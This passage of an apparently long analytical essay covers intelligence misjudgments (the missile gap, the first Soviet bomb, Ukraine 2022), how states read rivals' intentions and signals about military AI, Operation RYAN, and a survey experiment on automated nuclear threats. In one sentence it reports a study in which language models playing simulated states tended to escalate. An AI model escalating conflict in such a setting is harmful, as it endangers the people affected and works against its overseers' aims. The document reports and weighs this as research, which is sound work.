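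By then the United States had about 40 ICBMs. After Sputnik it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames the mistaken estimate for speeding up the arrival of ICBMs. The CIA's draft talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) claims that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the Soviet tests and space flights. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Sputnik would surely have alarmed Congress whatever the analysts had written.

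The forecasts were also less wrong over a longer period. In June 1961 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 launchers by mid-1964. The later estimate for that date, published by the Office of the Historian, was 205 to 235. The Soviet build-up came about three years later than the agencies had first expected.

### The Soviet atomic test

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's estimates office expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Steury observes that the estimates were becoming more precise but less accurate. The analysts repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. The National Security Archive has found that they repeated it again after the test, three days before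 President Harry Truman announced that the test had taken place.

British intelligence came closer, expecting a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Others were further off. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, according to War on the Rocks, and Truman thought it would never match the American achievement.

The CIA's error came mainly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Pre-war geological surveys showed little good ore on Soviet territory. The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, trusted these figures because they looked like hard data. They also based their timetable on the American project. But Soviet scientists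 had information from spies and help from German specialists, and they already knew that a bomb would work.

The clearest warning came from a source at a German factory in Bitterfeld, who reported from late 1946 that the plant was shipping very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no other plausible use in such quantities. From the shipments, analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

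In June 1947 the analysts noted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they objected that known Soviet ore could not supply a project of that size, and they based their estimate on the ore. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The same report's worst case assumed that the Soviet Union would progress as fast as the United States had, but no faster. That put the earliest date for a single bomb at January 1950, which was still later than the first Soviet test.

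Steury considers several explanations for the failure, including arrogance and the scientists' unfamiliarity with reports from spies. He also notes that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office had correctly judged whether the Soviet Union was about to attack the West, and that success may have made the bomb seem less urgent.

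### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence correctly judged that Russia intended to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but many officials and analysts misjudged how the two armies would perform. According to Fox News, General Mark Milley, the senior American officer, told lawmakers in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian planners made a similar error. EA WorldView, summarising a Royal United Services Institute study, reports that they intended to overrun the country in ten days and annex it by August. Russian forces had a 12-to-1 advantage near Kyiv but failed to take the city.

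In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Cohen and O'Brien argue that experts grossly overestimated Russia, and with remarkable certainty. They say the error did harm, because governments that expected Ukraine to lose quickly saw little point in arming it. O'Brien has elsewhere blamed a habit of counting tanks and aircraft and admiring their specifications while neglecting logistics, morale and corruption.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, replies that specialists on the Russian military have long known the limits of counting equipment, and that they did not agree that Russia would win quickly. She puts more of the blame on politicians and commentators. In January 2014 a conference at the NATO Defense College concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Weeks later Russia seized Crimea, and senior American officials were soon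 calling Russia a near-peer adversary. Several specialists warned at the time that the operation proved little about how Russian troops would fight, because it had met almost no resistance.

Specialists who wrote careful warnings can fairly object to the charge against the whole profession, but the critics also have a point. The forecast of a quick collapse did reach American lawmakers, and War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), by an analyst of the Russian military, acknowledges that Russia performed much worse than most had expected.

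An observer could have noticed how abruptly opinion of Russia's forces changed in 2014. The forces had not been transformed in a few weeks, so the old view or the new one was badly wrong, and perhaps both were. Russian planners may also have read too much into Crimea, but this is inferred from their timetable.

Fear of repeating an old failure may also have affected the American warnings. Rebekah Koffler, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, told Fox News that officials had the 11 September attacks, the Iraq War and the withdrawal from Afghanistan in mind and wanted to convey urgency. This is one former officer's opinion, but the incentive is plausible, since officials usually suffer less for a false alarm than for missing a real disaster.

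### What is on record about AI

Much of the talk about an "AI gap" is one person describing what others believe. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticised exaggerated warnings in Washington about a gap with China, without naming anyone who had made them. *Are you really in a race?* names Senator Tom Cotton as an example of American politicians' rhetoric about an AI arms race. But a senator's public warnings, like Symington's about missiles, mainly show what he wants others to believe and do not reveal what the intelligence agencies had estimated.

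The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is better evidence, because senior American officials admitted their surprise. President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik. The officials were describing their own beliefs, so this is a documented underestimate, but its size is unclear. Historians can put the 1949 error at almost four years because analysts had written down a predicted date. Measuring the DeepSeek error the same way would require an earlier forecast of when a Chinese company would reach that level at that cost.

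The surprise resembles the uranium case. In its 2022 article, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had advised Americans not to panic, because the United States and its allies dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact research and talent. It noted that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed after graduating. These are all inputs to AI development, as ore was to the Soviet bomb. DeepSeek's engineers managed with much less infrastructure than their American competitors, just as Soviet engineers had managed with ore that was sometimes only 1 or 2% uranium.

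The comparison has limits. Poor ore was a real handicap, and a shortage of advanced chips may be one too. R1 was also a commercial product, and its release did not show whether the Chinese armed forces could use such a model well.

Later assessments of China cover different parts of the problem. The British comparison of cyber capability measured published models, while Horowitz's worry about slow American adoption is a scholar's judgment about institutions. Both could be right, but neither is an estimate of the military AI that China has in service.

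The PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. These complaints document a Chinese view of Chinese officers, and the paper may print them to press for better training. They do not show how Chinese leaders rate American AI. An American who read them as proof that Beijing feels behind would be guessing, much as Air Force analysts guessed at Soviet aims when they settled on an estimate of 500 bombers.

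### What could do the satellite's work

Corona settled the missile dispute because early ICBMs needed large, fixed bases, and a satellite could eventually photograph every place where a base might be. Analysts could then show that missiles were absent, which is much harder than showing that they exist. Nobody can search a country for software this way. A government could copy a tracking program to a hundred command posts in a day without building anything a satellite could photograph.

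Human sources might come closest to revealing how well a rival's military AI works. Penkovsky told the CIA that senior Soviet generals considered their first ICBM a failure, and a well-placed officer could report that a rival's commanders think the same of their AI. But a single spy can be mistaken or planted. The CIA treated Penkovsky's report as tentative until the photographs supported it, and no comparable photographs would exist to check a spy's claims about software.

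Another approach is to copy the CIA's calculation about construction workers. Analysts could ask their own engineers what a working system would require, then look for those things in the rival's forces. The list might include sensors, data links, recordings to train the software on, and crews who practise with it. This should work best for the uses that most threaten nuclear deterrence. Software that hunts submarines or mobile launchers needs sensors in the sea, in the air or in orbit, and other states can detect at least some of these. Counting the sensors would give analysts a rough upper limit on what the software could achieve, but they still wouldn't know how close the rival had come to it. The method is weaker for cyber operations and planning, which need little special hardware.

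A bluff about AI could therefore last longer than Khrushchev's did. He and other Soviet spokesmen began exaggerating their missile progress in 1957, and the deception lasted more than four years. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other states might spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. Khrushchev's claims were believable partly because his engineers had launched a missile and a satellite. A state with one excellent public AI model would be in a similar position if it exaggerated what its armed forces could do.

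### Whether overestimates are the rule

Governments overrated their rivals in the cases of the German bomb and the missile gap, and *Are you really in a race?* adds further examples. In the 1970s, for instance, the Soviet Union believed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and ran an enormous secret programme of its own, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American one. But the essay's cases were selected to warn AI researchers against joining mistaken races, so they don't show that governments generally overrate their rivals. The essay concedes that there are also underestimates and correct estimates.

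Correct estimates get less study, because governments rarely hold inquiries into forecasts that came true. In an invented example, governments make 100 estimates, of which 70 are about right, 15 are too high and 15 are too low. Historians then write about 12 of the overestimates, 4 of the underestimates and 2 of the correct estimates. Two-thirds of these 18 accounts describe overestimates, although only 15% of the original estimates were too high. The accounts also cover three times as many overestimates as underestimates, although the two were equally common.

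The selection could also run the other way, making underestimates overrepresented. A surprise like the Soviet test prompts investigations immediately, while an overestimate may go unnoticed if the weapon never appears in a war and the archives stay closed. To find out which error is more common, researchers would have to score every forecast in a series, including the unremarkable ones. The missile estimates come close to such a series, but they cover only one weapon and one rival.

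An analyst therefore has no good reason to lower an estimate of a rival's AI just because the missile gap was false, or to raise it just because DeepSeek came as a surprise. Renz describes Western governments making this kind of adjustment with Russia. They had paid it too little attention before 2014 and resolved not to repeat the mistake, and by 2022 many of them greatly overestimated the army that marched on Kyiv.

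## Judging what the rival intends

A government could know exactly what a rival's tracking software can do and still not know why the rival built it. A state needs to locate its neighbour's mobile launchers whether it plans to destroy them or wants early warning of an attack. Governments have to infer intentions from indirect evidence, and officials in the same government often rely on different evidence.

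### Four kinds of evidence

A rival's military capabilities are the easiest evidence to count. Some scholars think a state should assume the worst about any rival strong enough to hurt it. Others treat arming as a sign of intent, because weapons are expensive and a state with modest aims has less reason to buy them. But the security dilemma predicts that frightened states also arm, so a rival that builds up its forces could be either ambitious or afraid.

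An observer can also look at past behaviour, such as whether the rival has invaded its neighbours or kept its treaties. This record shows what the rival chose to do, but leaders change, and two observers can explain the same invasion differently. Many theorists give special weight to acts that a state would be unwilling or unable to take if their message were false. For example, they would give more weight to the withdrawal of an army than to a promise of friendship, which a hostile state could make without giving anything up.

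Finally, a leader may rely on personal impressions of the other leader. In theory these should count for little, since someone who is lying can also be charming. But psychologists have found that people remember first-hand, emotionally engaging information better than statistics and give it more weight.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) tests three explanations of which evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. The first two predict that observers follow the rival's military strength or its costly actions, such as interventions and arms control agreements. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own "selective attention thesis", predicts that leaders notice evidence that is vivid or fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons.

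She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany. For each explanation, she checked whether opinions changed when it predicted they would, and whether officials gave the evidence it predicted as their reason. She calls a state expansionist if it is determined to extend its power, and opportunistic if it would like to but only when it expects to lose little by trying.

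| Observer | Evidence that carried weight | Judgment of Soviet intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser | A pattern of Soviet interventions, especially in Africa | Expansionist from 1978 |
| Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state | The same interventions, taken case by case | Opportunistic throughout |
| President Jimmy Carter | The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 | Opportunistic, then expansionist |
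| President Ronald Reagan | Soviet concessions and reforms, and his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev | Expansionist until 1987, then increasingly benign |
| Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary | Gorbachev's commitment to communism | Expansionist throughout |
| American intelligence agencies | The military balance | Varied with each agency's view of Soviet strength |

Carter changed his mind partly for personal reasons. He believed that he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had reached an understanding when they met in Vienna six months before the invasion. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

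Reagan responded to acts that required major sacrifice, including the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, but also to acts that required little. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some received exit permits. American officials still believed that Soviet military power was growing. If Reagan had judged Soviet intentions by capabilities, he would have had little reason to relax.

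The intelligence agencies did judge Soviet intentions by Soviet capabilities. In the late 1970s, agencies that thought the Soviet Union was confident in its strength predicted a more aggressive foreign policy than those that thought it was weaker. In the 1980s the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which Yarhi-Milo considers an important reason why they also overstated Soviet hostility. An agency that overestimates a rival's AI could likewise overstate the rival's hostility. Its report on the rival's intentions would then seem to confirm its report on the rival's capabilities, although both came from the same mistake.

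All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, because the archives of authoritarian states are too thin for this kind of work. Her thesis also cannot predict when observers will change their minds. And because she did not ask whose judgments were right, her findings explain how leaders judge a rival without showing which evidence they should trust. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev looks wise in hindsight. But after meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his sister that Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word, and six months later Hitler occupied Prague.

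### How the judgment goes wrong

People tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Psychologists call this an attribution error. A government that puts its forces on alert thinks the situation left it no choice, but when its rival does the same, it sees proof that the rival is aggressive. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a dangerous version in which a threatened state responds harshly, and the state that provoked it overlooks its own part and sees unprovoked malice. The Carter administration argued over how to explain Soviet behaviour. In June 1978 Brzezinski recorded one view that the Soviet Union had trampled on the rules of détente, and another that it was essentially reacting to American steps.

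A related error is to assume that one's own forces look defensive to the rival. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had assumed America's deeds made its good intentions clear to everyone. After three years in office, he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. Leaders who assume this see no reason to reassure the rival, and they dismiss its complaints as propaganda.

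Some observers assume bad faith, so even friendly acts look like tricks to them. Weinberger conceded that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the treaty it wanted on intermediate-range missiles, but still saw no sign that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. When the Soviet Union announced a large troop cut in 1956, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested that the men might make atomic weapons instead.

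A calculation with invented numbers shows why friendly acts may fail to change such a person's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival is hostile, or odds of 4 to 1. The rival then makes a concession that a peaceful state would make with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.3. The concession divides the odds by three, so the chance of hostility falls to 57%. After three such independent concessions, it is about 13%. But if the observer believes that a hostile state, hoping to deceive, would be just as likely as a peaceful one to make each concession, the estimate stays at 80% however many there are.

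The two observers start with the same suspicion and differ only in what they think a hostile state would do. The second is sometimes right, since a clever aggressor might well offer concessions that give up little. The mistake is to assume that a hostile state would make any possible concession, even one that would weaken it. An official could guard against this mistake by writing down beforehand what a hostile rival would refuse to do.

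Wishful thinking leads to the opposite error. A government that dreads war, or can't afford to rearm, may prefer to believe that a hostile rival has limited aims. Wishful thinking probably influenced Chamberlain, although historians find it hard to tell it apart from an honest misjudgment. Britain was rearming while he negotiated, so he was not simply ignoring the danger.

A group of advisers does not reliably correct these errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on tendencies such as reading deliberate intent into other people's acts and valuing an offer less because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones.

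According to *The Damocles Delusion*, people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling when they assess threats, and they perceive more danger. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language American officials used during the Cold War. If this applies to AI, a country that takes the lead could become more afraid of its rivals.

### Whether it helps to take the rival's view

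The obvious remedy is to look at the situation from the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. They examined whether people overlook how threatening their own country's defensive actions appear, and whether prompting them to consider the other country's perspective would make them more conciliatory.

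Respondents in both countries reasoned in the way that drives the security dilemma, especially those in China. Taking the rival's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. The effect depended on what they already believed. People who think a rival is frightened may imagine its fear and want to calm it, but those who think it is aggressive may imagine its plans and want to stop them.

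The respondents were not leaders, but Kertzer compared elites with ordinary citizens across 162 pairs of experimental results and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. This makes the finding more relevant to officials, though none of the participants was responding to a real nuclear alert.

Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph on competition between the United States and China. She finds that American observers tend towards egocentric bias, interpreting the rival through their own outlook, while Chinese observers tend towards adversarial perceptions. Trying to take a rival's perspective can therefore make a conflict worse, but she still considers it necessary and recommends training officials to think more flexibly.

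*The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation* (Baker, 2019) describes a more hopeful case, in which empathy among American officials helped reduce tension with Iran. One possible reason is that diplomats hear directly from the other side, whose answers can correct what they imagined, while survey respondents have only their imagination. If so, giving officials evidence of a rival's fears will help more than asking them to imagine those fears.

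### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union's fear of an American attack in the early 1980s is the best-known case of a nuclear power misjudging a rival's intentions. Historians still disagree about how strong the fear was.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint effort to detect the preparations. They called it RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941, which Stalin had refused to believe was coming, and Andropov did not want to repeat that failure.

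Much of the public evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for the British. In February 1983 Moscow sent his station a list of signs to watch for. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings and follow the movements of senior officials. They were also to look for blood drives and any rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors gave blood for free. East German files contain a later KGB list of 292 indicators.

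A list of 292 warning signs produces false alarms even when nothing is happening. If each sign had a 5% chance of looking unusual in a quiet week (an invented figure), analysts should expect about 15 alarms every quiet week. They would need to know this normal number before they could treat a rise as a warning. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

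The KGB also used a computer model. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report declassified in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic measures. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

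The KGB had, in effect, built the capabilities theory of intentions into software. The designers assumed that the United States would become more likely to attack as its advantage grew, an assumption the program could not test. A weak Soviet economy could therefore push the score towards danger even if American plans had not changed.

Events in 1983 made the fear more plausible. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners worried that these could reach important targets within minutes.

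From 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. They ran such exercises regularly, but this one included new message formats and periods of radio silence, and it simulated forces moving through every level of alert. According to Gordievsky, Moscow wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against responding in kind.

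In May 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded in a joint estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and were using talk of war to influence opinion at home and in the West. The advisory board disagreed in 1990. It thought the Soviet fear had probably been genuine, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger.

The historian Simon Miles used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He found that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. His evidence makes it hard to believe that the indicator system nearly started a war that week. It reveals less about the small group around Andropov, because many of the top Soviet records remain closed. The air alerts also still need an explanation.

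The longer-term fear of an attack seems well supported, since the KGB is unlikely to have started a worldwide search for signs of something its leaders thought impossible. The evidence that they expected an attack during the Able Archer exercise in 1983 is much weaker. Popular accounts often merge the two claims, so anyone who cites 1983 as a warning about AI should say which one they mean.

### One AI system, several purposes

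Theorists of the security dilemma think the danger is greatest when observers can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Much military AI is hard to classify as either. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images could alert its owner when the launchers leave their bases, help missile defences cover the areas a launch might come from, or give bombers and missiles the coordinates for a disarming strike. A network of underwater sensors might protect a state's own submarines while helping it hunt its rival's.

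Johnson worries that a nuclear-armed rival will see conventional systems built for defence as a threat to its ability to retaliate. This can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but doesn't expect its rival to see the act as escalatory. For example, a state might move extra tracking drones towards a border during a crisis to get better warning, and the rival could conclude that the search for its launchers had begun.

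He also describes a paradox of dependence. When armed forces rely on data networks, the networks become attractive targets, and both sides gain a reason to strike first. A state that probes its rival's network might be gathering intelligence, looking for flaws in its own similar system, or preparing to disable the rival's sensors, and the victim may not be able to tell which.

The calculation about concessions also applies to buying the tracking software. If a state planning a first strike and a state afraid of one would each buy it with probability 0.9, the purchase is no evidence of which kind of state the rival is. An intelligence service that judges intentions by capabilities would still be tempted to treat the purchase as a sign of hostility.

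The other kinds of evidence also have weaknesses. Armed forces have used modern AI in few crises, so observers have little past behaviour to examine. A personal meeting might reveal whether a leader wants war, but the leader may not know what officers have connected the AI to. The leader's successor could also turn a warning system into a targeting system without buying anything a foreign observer would notice.

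Analysts would do better to look for things that only one purpose requires. A disarming strike needs enough weapons within range, a fast link from the tracking software to the units that fire them, and probably exercises in hitting many targets at once. A warning system needs none of these, but it does need a link to the national warning centre. This test is imperfect, because a state may keep the same weapons and links for a conventional war, but it narrows the possibilities more than examining the software alone.

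### Whether Russia and the West mean the same by deterrence

A rival may also have a different idea of what its forces are for. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently and that AI will make the resulting misreadings worse. In the West, deterrence usually means threatening to respond to an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Russian strategists include active measures to restrain an opponent beforehand, in peace as well as war, and they combine nuclear forces with conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations.

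Russia's 2024 statement of nuclear policy calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Zatsepina connects this with "reflexive control", a Russian military idea about shaping what opponents perceive so that they choose what Russia wants. A Western observer might mistake a Russian move of this kind, meant to restrain the West, for preparation for war.

She also expects each state to build its own assumptions about deterrence into its AI. A system designed around one doctrine would then misinterpret the moves of a state that follows another, and would do so quickly, in ways its operators could not inspect. Leaders might trust its output because it seemed more objective than an adviser's opinion.

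The first part of the argument has reasonable support. Zatsepina cites Russian doctrine from 2010 to 2024 and specialists who read Russian military writing. As an example of Western misreading, she points to analysts who believed that Russia planned to exploit a gap in low-yield nuclear weapons, although the specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such premise in Russian strategy. But published doctrine is partly a message to foreigners, and a government that prizes ambiguity may not follow it in a crisis. The contrast with the West is also less sharp than she suggests, because the United States also leaves some doubt about when it would use nuclear weapons.

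The second part has much less evidence behind it. Zatsepina calls her analysis conceptual and makes no empirical claims about how Russia is integrating AI into its nuclear decisions. She cites an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models playing simulated states tended to escalate. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that differences in doctrine caused the escalation. Researchers could test her claim by training one group of systems on only their own side's doctrine and another on both sides' doctrines, giving both groups the same ambiguous moves to interpret, and comparing their errors with those of human analysts.

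The KGB's computer model is perhaps the nearest historical parallel. Its designers built a Soviet theory of American behaviour into it, much as she fears, and it produced a precise number. But nobody has shown how much that number influenced the Politburo, and the same officials held the theory before they had the computer.

AI might even reduce misjudgment by helping leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, a proposal Zatsepina attributes to Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler. She doubts this will happen without transparent algorithms and mutual trust. Some uses, such as a shared crisis channel, do need both. But an American analyst could use a language model to study thousands of Russian military articles without Moscow's cooperation. Whether this improved the analyst's understanding would depend on how well the model handled articles that might be deliberately misleading.

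## Sending and reading signals about AI

A government that expects a rival to misread it can try to signal its resolve, meaning how much loss and risk it will accept before giving way, or signal that it plans no attack. Either way, a bluffing government would use the same words. Political scientists have studied what makes some messages more believable than others, mostly in cases involving troops, alliances and public threats, and rarely in cases involving AI.

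### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a message hard to fake. One is for a leader to tie her hands by creating a penalty for backing out later. For example, she might declare in public that her country will answer any sabotage of its military data centres with force. If she then backs down, voters and allies will notice and may punish her, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost.

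A leader who sinks costs spends money up front that she cannot recover, whatever happens next. She might spend a billion dollars moving surveillance drones, their crews and the computers that process their images to a threatened ally. The expense does not oblige her to defend the ally, but a leader who cared little about the ally would probably not have paid it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that Fearon's standard example, mobilising troops, works in both ways. It costs money now, and it improves the country's chances in a war, which changes what the leader will want to do later.

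A sunk cost is informative when a committed state would pay it and an indifferent one would not. Suppose a committed state values its ally at 50 and an indifferent one values it at 20, and either could save the ally by convincing the rival that it would fight. Only the committed state would pay 30 to do this, so a rival that sees a payment of 30 can tell which kind of state it faces. Both would pay 10, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a payment of 10.

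Patell and Guest also use two kinds of cost that the political scientist Kai Quek has described. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Signal | When the state pays | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to answer sabotage of data centres with force |
| Sinking costs | Now, whatever it does later | Moving drones, crews and computers to an ally |
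| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Running that surveillance network every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the money if it acts as it signaled | Depositing assets that it forfeits if it uses AI against another state's survival |

Spending on AI is harder for a rival to interpret than spending on troops. An army division has no civilian use, but a government that builds a data centre can rent it out or use it for research. The rival should count only what the government gives up by building it, which may be very little. A 50 billion dollar data centre could therefore be a weaker signal than a much cheaper network of sensors that only watches one border.

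### Showing a capability or hiding it

Many military capabilities work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. A state that can exploit a flaw in a rival's communications network, for example, loses that ability once the rival finds and repairs the flaw. Brendan Green and Austin Long examined whether states should hide or reveal such capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A state that hides a capability preserves its value for war but gains no peacetime influence from it, because the rival doesn't know it exists. Revealing it may deter or coerce the rival, but also allows the rival to start looking for a remedy. Green and Long argue that the choice depends largely on how easily the rival could counter the capability and whether the state has other ways to do the same job.

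Evan Montgomery's *Signals of Strength* (2020) is about how states use demonstrations, such as weapons tests and exercises, to try to change how others judge their military power. A missile test works well for this because foreign radars can track the flight. AI is harder to demonstrate. A government could release a video of its software finding mobile launchers in satellite images, but foreign analysts could not tell whether its engineers had chosen easy images or how many failures they had left out.

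The most convincing demonstration would use the rival's own forces. A state might privately give its rival a list of where the rival's launchers had been the previous Tuesday. The list would be very hard to fake, but sharing it could be very dangerous. The earlier hypothetical state has 100 launchers and thinks ten survivors are enough to deter an attack. If secret tracking software would let an attacker destroy 95 launchers, the defender has lost its deterrent without knowing it. Once the defender sees the list, it can move its launchers more often and buy decoys. Perhaps 40 launchers would then survive, and the attacker would lose its advantage. Until the decoys arrive, the defender also has a strong reason to adopt launch on warning.

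Hiding the software can also be dangerous, because a defender that wrongly trusts its launchers may take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. The attacker, having led its rival to underestimate it, may then have to fight a war that an honest display would have prevented.

Software could make it easier to reveal a capability, because a state could show an old version and keep a better one, or retrain the system after the rival adapted. Green and Long describe this situation, in which a state has another way to do the same job. But the rival could also use AI to design better decoys, and it isn't clear which side would adapt faster.

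An analyst can't learn much from a rival's silence about its military AI, because the rival may have nothing or may have something too valuable to show. A demonstration is also ambiguous, because the rival may be strong, may be bluffing as Khrushchev did about his missiles, or may be showing a system it expects to replace soon.

### How the receiver's beliefs change a signal

Fearon's theory is simplest when sender and receiver agree on what the sender gives up or risks by an act. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon used a survey experiment to test how members of the Israeli parliament read such acts. Both public threats and military mobilisation made a foreign state look more resolved. But the politicians differed widely in how much they believed the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, while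 their military and political experience did not.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) used the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme to study reassurance. In two survey experiments on the American public, costly signals from Iran most changed the minds of the people who had needed reassurance least, so the signals increased disagreement among Americans. This fits Weinberger's refusal to be reassured by Gorbachev.

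AI adds a further problem, because one government may see a signal that the other never sent. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo's success as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, came from DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent. An American company that launches a model to please its customers could similarly alarm a foreign general staff, and the American government might never learn of the alarm.

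A sender can allow for this by asking what its rival would consider a sacrifice. Suppose the United States withdrew an AI planning tool from its nuclear command posts as a friendly gesture. American officers who relied on the tool would consider this a sacrifice, but Chinese officers who thought the tool was unreliable might assume that the Americans had reached the same conclusion.

### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

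A leader who threatens another nuclear power with nuclear attack is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. One possible way around this is to hand the decision to a machine that doesn't weigh the consequences. In *Out of the Loop* (2025, also published in *International Organization*), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people would find such a threat more believable. They treat automation as an extreme way of tying one's own hands, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

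The participants, all British, read about a crisis in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In this version, he adds only that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack, and he does not mention using nuclear weapons.

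Participants then read an explicit threat that if NATO crossed the line, Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. Some read that Putin would control the launch, while others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically once its sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those given the automated version also read that the system was switched on.

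| Study | Participants | Date | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 members of the public | September 2023 | Each person read one explicit threat, which stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision |
| 2 | About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | The same, without the statement about the final decision |
| 3 | 117 members of parliament (MPs) | October 2024 | The wording of study 2, but each MP read both explicit threats in random order and answered fewer questions |

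In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35% after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. Participants also became less willing to help Estonia militarily in ways that Putin had not ruled out.

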